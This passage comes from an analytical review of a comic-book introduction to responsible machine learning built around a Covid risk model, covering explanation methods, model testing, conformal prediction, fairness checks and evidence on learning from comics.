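Kidney disease ranks fifth in overall importance to the model but second in Steve's oscillations, although he doesn't have it. Its overall importance is lower because only 173 of the 10,000 spring patients had it, but Steve's prediction would change a great deal if he developed it. Cardiovascular disease, which he does have, scores much lower for him. Oscillations therefore show which changes to his record would move the prediction most, but they don't explain why his risk is high.

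The chapter warns that changing one variable without changing the others can again produce unrealistic patients. This happens in its own printout, where Steve's age profile begins with a newborn boy who has cardiovascular disease. Steve's age score of 0.229 includes the forest's predictions for that baby.

The comic also warns that random forests often produce jagged profiles, with narrow peaks or places where a patient's predicted risk falls just because the patient is older. This happens because each tree's prediction jumps at certain ages, and averaging the trees only partly smooths out the jumps. In the real study, Biecek's group also tested a boosting model (one that adds trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones), constrained so that the predicted risk could move in only one direction. Biecek writes that it gave very promising results but that the comic had no room for it.

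The chapter plots all four age profiles for Steve on one chart, and the predictions differ most at the oldest ages. In the trained models, the risk climbs very quickly from 60 and soon reaches high values, while the CDC model has its big jump over 80. For a 76-year-old, the CDC table gives a risk of 0.084, about a quarter of the tuned Python forest's 0.344. Part of the gap comes from Steve's heart disease, which the table doesn't take into account. The coefficients of the workshop's logistic regression also imply a higher risk for him, roughly 0.3.

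The table does better with patients aged 85 or over. It gives them all a risk of 23.7%, and 26% of the simulated summer patients in that group died. An analyst who trusted the tuned forest everywhere because it had the best AUC would have no reason to check this.

The chapter ends with the question "Is this the end?" and says that analysts could go on to study groups of variables or the model's errors. By then Beta and Bit have learned that risk rises with age closer to exponentially than linearly. The chapter says they could use this to build new models, but leaves that to readers for lack of space. The 2022 edition promises to turn knowledge from good models into better ones, but all four models are finished before the explanations begin, so readers see how to learn from a model but not how to use that knowledge to build a better one.

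### From analysis to app

The 2022 edition treats deployment, the delivery of the final model to its users, as a phase of the model's life cycle. According to Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, at the end of the story the three characters release their app only after they are satisfied with the explanations and some analyses of individual risk.

The 2023 edition keeps this phase as its last chapter, *Step 10. Model Deployment*. It reports that tens of thousands of people used the real calculator within two months. Most of the chapter describes dashboards for examining models. Arena can compare all four Covid models, and modelStudio saves a set of interactive charts as a web page that analysts can email. These dashboards help a team decide whether a model is ready, but the chapter doesn't teach the monitoring and updates that running a public service also involves.

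The dashboards put into practice another of Biecek's ideas, that no single explanation is enough. In *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023) extend Breiman's Rashomon effect from models to explanations, which can also give different or even contradictory pictures of one model. They recommend a sequence in which each chart prompts the next question. In a user study, they showed machine learning experts a prediction of acute kidney injury with one explanation, then added more. The results indicated that seeing several explanations may improve people's accuracy and confidence in their decisions. This gives some support to the comic's step-by-step approach, though the study tested experts and the comic was made for beginners.

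### Explaining in order to question

Biecek considers the usual names for these methods, explainable AI and interpretable machine learning, partly wrong. In his post on the making of the comic, he writes that not every model is interpretable and that "explainable" draws attention to the psychology of explanation. Analysts rarely want a model to explain something as a teacher would to a student, and more often want to "justify the model's prediction so we can question them". He prefers "Explanatory Model Analysis" because it parallels exploratory data analysis, in which analysts look through data before they know what they will find. The 2023 edition follows this preference less strictly and introduces "XAI's methods" and an "XAI pyramid".

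In 2021, the book treated justifying a prediction as a step towards questioning it. Biecek later contrasted the two in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), written with Wojciech Samek, a specialist in explainable AI. Biecek and Samek apply Breiman's idea of two cultures to explanation, and call the cultures BLUE and RED after the teams that defend and attack computer systems in security exercises. BLUE explanations are for patients, customers and other users, and should be simple enough to help them trust or challenge a decision. RED explanations help developers and researchers find faults in a model or learn something from it, and may be as technical as necessary.

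They argue that researchers have neglected the RED side. They also reject the common beliefs that a single best explanation method exists, that there is always a "true" explanation to find, and that every new method needs a study with ordinary users. Such a study makes little sense for a tool that only developers will see. When an explanation conflicts with an expert's view, it may be correctly showing a fault in the model.

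The paper cites the comic, adapts one of its charts, and uses a Covid risk model for vaccination as an example. A patient might ask why someone else is ahead in the queue, while a developer might ask where the model fails. The comic's methods mostly help the developer. A later paper, *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), uses the RED and BLUE division to match explanations to their audiences.

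The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can make a bad model look trustworthy, and that every model needs RED ones. They add that as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse, and that a readable model can still be biased. This is a good argument for examining simple models too, but a weaker one for choosing the comic's forest over the workshop's logistic regression.

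*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) extends the programme to large models such as those behind chatbots. Researchers in "model science" use many datasets to study one trained model, instead of fitting many models to one dataset as data scientists traditionally do. The work consists of verifying the model, explaining it, controlling its behaviour, and designing the interface through which people examine it. Under explanation, Biecek and Samek again describe a move from "justifying" predictions to "questioning" models.

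The paper's evaluation scale runs from level 0, no testing, to level 5, where testers with full access to the model's internals try to make it fail. Testing on the training data is level 1, and using a random split or cross-validation is level 2. Level 3 uses data from another time, place or device, so Beta and Bit reach it with their summer patients. At level 4, testers look for failures without seeing inside the model. One of the paper's examples is a driver who gives an insurer false information to get a lower price. For a vaccine queue, a tester could check how far a person would move up by claiming an illness. Steve's score for kidney disease suggests it could be a long way.

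The 2025 paper is also more cautious about explanations than the comic. It cites research in which data scientists misread the output of explanation tools and became overconfident in their models, and a study in which explanations made people more likely to follow a model when it was wrong. People can also manipulate explanations to hide biased reasoning. These findings apply to the comic's charts, because a break-down plot of Steve's risk looks just as convincing when the forest's prediction is wrong.

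In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) disputes the claim that true explanations are an illusion. He argues that a correct answer exists, though it is hard to find, and that it is the causal model governing the system. The two positions conflict less when an analyst only wants to know what the forest does, because the software can calculate exactly how the forest's prediction for Steve changes with age. But Steve can't learn from any chart of those predictions whether treating his heart disease would lower his risk of dying.

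## Who uses the book, and what does it leave out?

In the July 2021 announcement, Biecek and colleagues promised material that would require no knowledge of machine learning and would interest both high-school students and experienced analysts. Łukasz Rajkowski, an editor of *Delta*, writes in his endorsement on Beta and Bit's page about the book that an open mind and solid high-school mathematics are enough, but that finishing the book won't make anyone an expert.

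The text pages require more background than the comic pages. The opening chapter of MI2's 2023 edition describes a model as an object that turns an n × p matrix into a vector of n predictions, then defines one as a Python class. It explains what the code does but doesn't teach the programming languages it uses. Later pages use expected values and averages over every possible order of the variables.

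The authors also expect more of people who take their courses. MI2's 2022 workshop assumed that participants knew R and the basics of predictive models, and Biecek's 2023 tutorial assumed the same with Python. *Two day trainings ‘Introduction to Responsible ML in R or Python’* (Biecek, 2021) is for people who can load data, explore it and fit something like a linear regression. A high-school student can follow the book's story, but the code suits someone who already programs. Biecek says the book takes two hours to read, which leaves little time for running the code.

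### Workshops and translations

Biecek, Kozak and two colleagues taught from the material before the comic came out, in a three-hour workshop on 7 July 2021 at useR!, the annual conference for R users. Participants built, checked and deployed a model, following the same steps as Beta and Bit in the comic.

A year later the team offered the workshop in five languages at once. ResponsibleML's *How many languages do we need to learn about responsible machine learning?* traces this idea to the book's translations. The table combines the list of translators on the Beta and Bit project page with the teachers and places listed in useR! 2022's *Tutorials* (2022).

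| Language | Translators | Teacher at useR! 2022 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (original) | Przemysław Biecek | 200 |
| Polish | Kozak, Zawada, Baniecki and Biecek | Anna Kozak | 40 |
| Spanish | Juan C. Correa and Yanina Bellini Saibene | Juan Correa | 40 |
| Turkish | Mustafa Çavuş and Özlem Kurt Çavuş | Mustafa Çavuş | 40 |
| Vietnamese | Lý Hoàng Thiên | Lý Hoàng Thiên | 20 |
| German | Gero Szepannek | none | none |

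Fewer people may have attended than the 340 places allowed. Four of the five teachers had worked or studied at the Warsaw University of Technology, so much of the known teaching from the book comes from people close to its authors. The exception is Correa, of the CESA business school in Bogotá. The Polish and Vietnamese titles omit the word "responsible" and describe the book only as an introduction to building models.

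Biecek also planned monthly two-day trainings from January to May 2022, held online in small groups, at 899 euros a person. Each participant would get a printed copy of the comic. The agenda included gradient boosting, which the comic left out for lack of space. A minicourse on 22 October 2025 used the comic's title but was based mainly on the textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*.

By January 2025, 60 people had starred the comic's code repository on GitHub and seven had made their own copy, according to the index entry for Biecek and colleagues. These numbers are small compared with DALEX's downloads, but they don't include people who read the book online or on paper without starring or copying the repository.

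### The 2022 review

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues recommend the book as complementary reading for machine learning courses. They consider it an intuitive starting point for beginners and refer more expert readers to longer sources. They most like its message that analysis is more than "fiddling with black-box algorithms and praying for the best".

At least one of the four reviewers, Fernando Marmolejo-Ramos, had already endorsed the book in its online edition. Another, Juan C. Correa, lists the same business school in Bogotá as the Juan Correa who taught the Spanish workshop, and he is almost certainly the book's Spanish translator. The translation, *La Guía del Viajero al Aprendizaje Automático Responsable* (Smarterpoland.PL, 2022), came out on 4 May, four months before the review. The review's praise therefore carries less weight than an outsider's would, but its criticism is easier to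 trust because neither man had an obvious reason to exaggerate the book's faults.

One of their suggestions is logistic regression, which they describe as easier to interpret than complex algorithms and about as accurate. The authors had used logistic regression in their workshop that June, with results close to the forest's.

Biecek left most of the mathematics to the textbook for lack of space, and the reviewers accept this. They also point out that the book covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from records with known outcomes, and only data in tables. It leaves out text, images and time series, as well as methods such as clustering that work without known outcomes. These gaps are also excusable in a 52-page introduction. The other omissions affect the Covid example itself.

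### Cause and effect

The reviewers observe that the book presents its models without implying that they reveal causes. They think this is a reasonable way to teach, because they consider research on machine learning and causality to be still in its infancy, but they urge readers not to ignore causality. "Infancy" seems too strong, since useR! 2022 offered a three-hour tutorial on causal machine learning, with working R software, on the same day as the comic's workshop.

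Beta and Bit rank people by risk, but a health service trying to save the most lives needs to know whose risk the vaccine would reduce the most, which is a causal question. Suppose the vaccine would halve one patient's 10% risk and cut another's 8% risk by nine-tenths. The first patient's risk would fall by 5 percentage points and the second's by 7.2, yet the model puts the first patient ahead.

Ranking people by risk gives the right order if the vaccine reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. That may be a sensible assumption early in a pandemic, but readers can't test it with the book's data, which date from before anyone in Poland could get a vaccine outside a trial.

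### Hypotheses and extrapolation

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues add that the book does not stress verifying hypotheses or the limits of extrapolating results. They particularly worry about people who think a statistically significant result makes the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) improbable.

The 2022 workshop shows how a beginner could make this mistake. Its summary table compares patients who died with those who survived, and gives a p-value of 0.037 for sex. This means that if sex and death were unrelated, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3.7% of the time. The materials don't explain that this is not the same as a 3.7% chance that they are unrelated. The p-value is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the workshop's logistic regression, which adjusts for age and illness, men have about twice the odds of dying that women do, and the p-value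 falls below 0.0001.

The criticism about extrapolation is only partly fair. Beta and Bit test their models on a later season, and the 2023 edition warns that its starting risk is out of date. But the opening chapter says the same process works for house prices and credit scores, and the book gives readers little help deciding where a model fitted to Polish patients stops being reliable.

### Uncertainty and conformal prediction

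A model returns a prediction for any patient, however unusual, without showing how far to trust it. The reviewers consider this a critical problem in medicine and recommend conformal prediction, a framework from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues that works with any model. A common version replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers:

1. Set aside n patients with known outcomes whom the model has not seen.
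2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A patient who died after a predicted risk of 0.3 scores 0.7.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.
4. For a new patient, keep every outcome whose score would be no higher than the limit.

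With 99 patients and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest score. The set then has at least a 90% chance of containing the true outcome if the new patients come from the same population as the ones set aside. The death rate falls between the book's two datasets, so this condition may not hold.

The basic version would be of little use for predicting Covid deaths. Always answering "survives" would satisfy a 90% guarantee while missing every death, just as it would give high accuracy. Analysts can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each outcome.

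The output of the workshop's forest is enough to estimate those limits. At α = 0.1, the set would include "dies" for patients with a predicted risk above about 0.10, and "survives" for those below about 0.13. The forest predicts a risk of 0.33 for Steve, the 76-year-old with heart disease, so his set would contain only "dies", although he has a two-in-three chance of living according to the same model. More than four in five of the summer patients whose set would contain only "dies" survived.

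Conformal prediction, at least in this form, suits this task poorly because Beta and Bit want a good ranking and users of the public calculator want a trustworthy probability. A margin of error would help more and take up little space in a short book. For the workshop forest's AUC of 0.944, a standard approximation based on 233 deaths and 9,767 survivors gives a margin of about 0.02 either way. The margin is narrower for the difference between two models tested on the same patients, but tuning the forest raised its AUC by only 0.002.

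### Does the book check for fairness?

The book appears to leave out fairness. The preface to the 2022 edition mentions it, but Biecek and colleagues list 13 entries in that edition's table of contents, and none is about fairness. The 2022 workshop has no fairness section either, and its closest material is a set of separate risk curves for people with and without diabetes or heart disease. In the 2023 tutorial, which follows the online edition step by step, the word appears only in a closing list of reasons to examine models.

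The authors had tools for addressing fairness. Baniecki and colleagues put fairness in the title of their paper on the Python version of DALEX. For R, Wiśniewski and Biecek (2022) present a separate package, *fairmodels*, as a way to detect and reduce bias in models that sort cases into two classes. According to ResponsibleML's *MI2 talks at useR! 2021* (2021), the first workshop, in 2021, was going to use *fairmodels*. The later teaching materials do not cover fairness.

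These tools compare a model's results between groups. One common test, equal opportunity, uses the true positive rate (TPR), another name for recall. R-bloggers' *fairmodels* gives 0.1 as an example of an acceptable gap, so a model passes if

|TPR(group 1) − TPR(group 2)| < 0.1

Suppose a health service gives a pulse oximeter to everyone whose predicted risk is above some cutoff.

| Invented example | Died | Flagged among them | True positive rate |
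|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 108 | 0.90 |
| Women | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |

The gap is 0.15, so the model fails the test. A quarter of the women who died would have gone without an oximeter, compared with a tenth of the men. A model that missed too many men would also fail.

After a failed test, someone still has to decide what to do. In the workshop's logistic regression, being male raises the predicted risk about as much as being eight years older. With a single cutoff, a man qualifies for an oximeter roughly eight years earlier than a woman with the same illnesses. If the risks are accurate, this sends the devices to the people in most danger, but it could also produce a gap like the one in the table. A lower cutoff for women would narrow the gap, but some devices would then go to women at lower risk than men who go without. Readers could run the comparison on the book's own files, which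 record sex and age. The files don't record income or ethnicity, so readers can't use them to check for those kinds of bias.

### Do comics help people learn?

The best recent evidence comes from *Data Comics for Education* (Shan, Echeverria and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made four pairs of ordinary charts and comics, with each pair showing the same climate or energy data in both formats. They drew the comics with the help of an image generator. Each of 60 university students saw two charts and two comics, chosen at random. For each one, students answered two questions that required finding a fact and two that tested their understanding of the data, and the scoring corrected for lucky guesses.

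| Task | Median score, charts | Median score, comics | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.156 |
| Understanding one insight | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| Understanding several insights | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.406 |

Across all questions, the median rose from 0.333 with charts to 0.750 with comics. Students who were better at reading charts did better in both formats, and the comics helped weak and strong chart readers about equally. The book is aimed at both schoolchildren and analysts, and this result suggests a comic might help both groups without closing the gap between them.

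Most of the students came from science and technology subjects, and the study used only four pairs. The comics also had explanatory notes and highlights, so the advantage may come from those more than from the panels and characters. Earlier research partly supports this explanation. Shan and colleagues cite a study by Gómez Ortega and colleagues in which people found comics more engaging than annotated charts, but with no significant difference in accuracy, speed or recall. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that comics improved understanding and recall compared with infographics. Zdanovic and colleagues found no significant advantage for data storytelling, which includes data comics, when people only had to look up information.

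None of this research measured whether people learned to build or examine a model, and no published study appears to have tested this book on its readers. The book also differs from a data comic, which puts the data into its panels. Beta and Bit's panels mostly tell a story, so readers who skip the text pages would get little of the benefit that Shan and colleagues measured.

Some of the students also complained that a comic steers readers, leaving them less room to draw their own conclusions. That would be a serious drawback in a book about how to question models. The book's code lets readers test Beta's decisions, but only if they can program.
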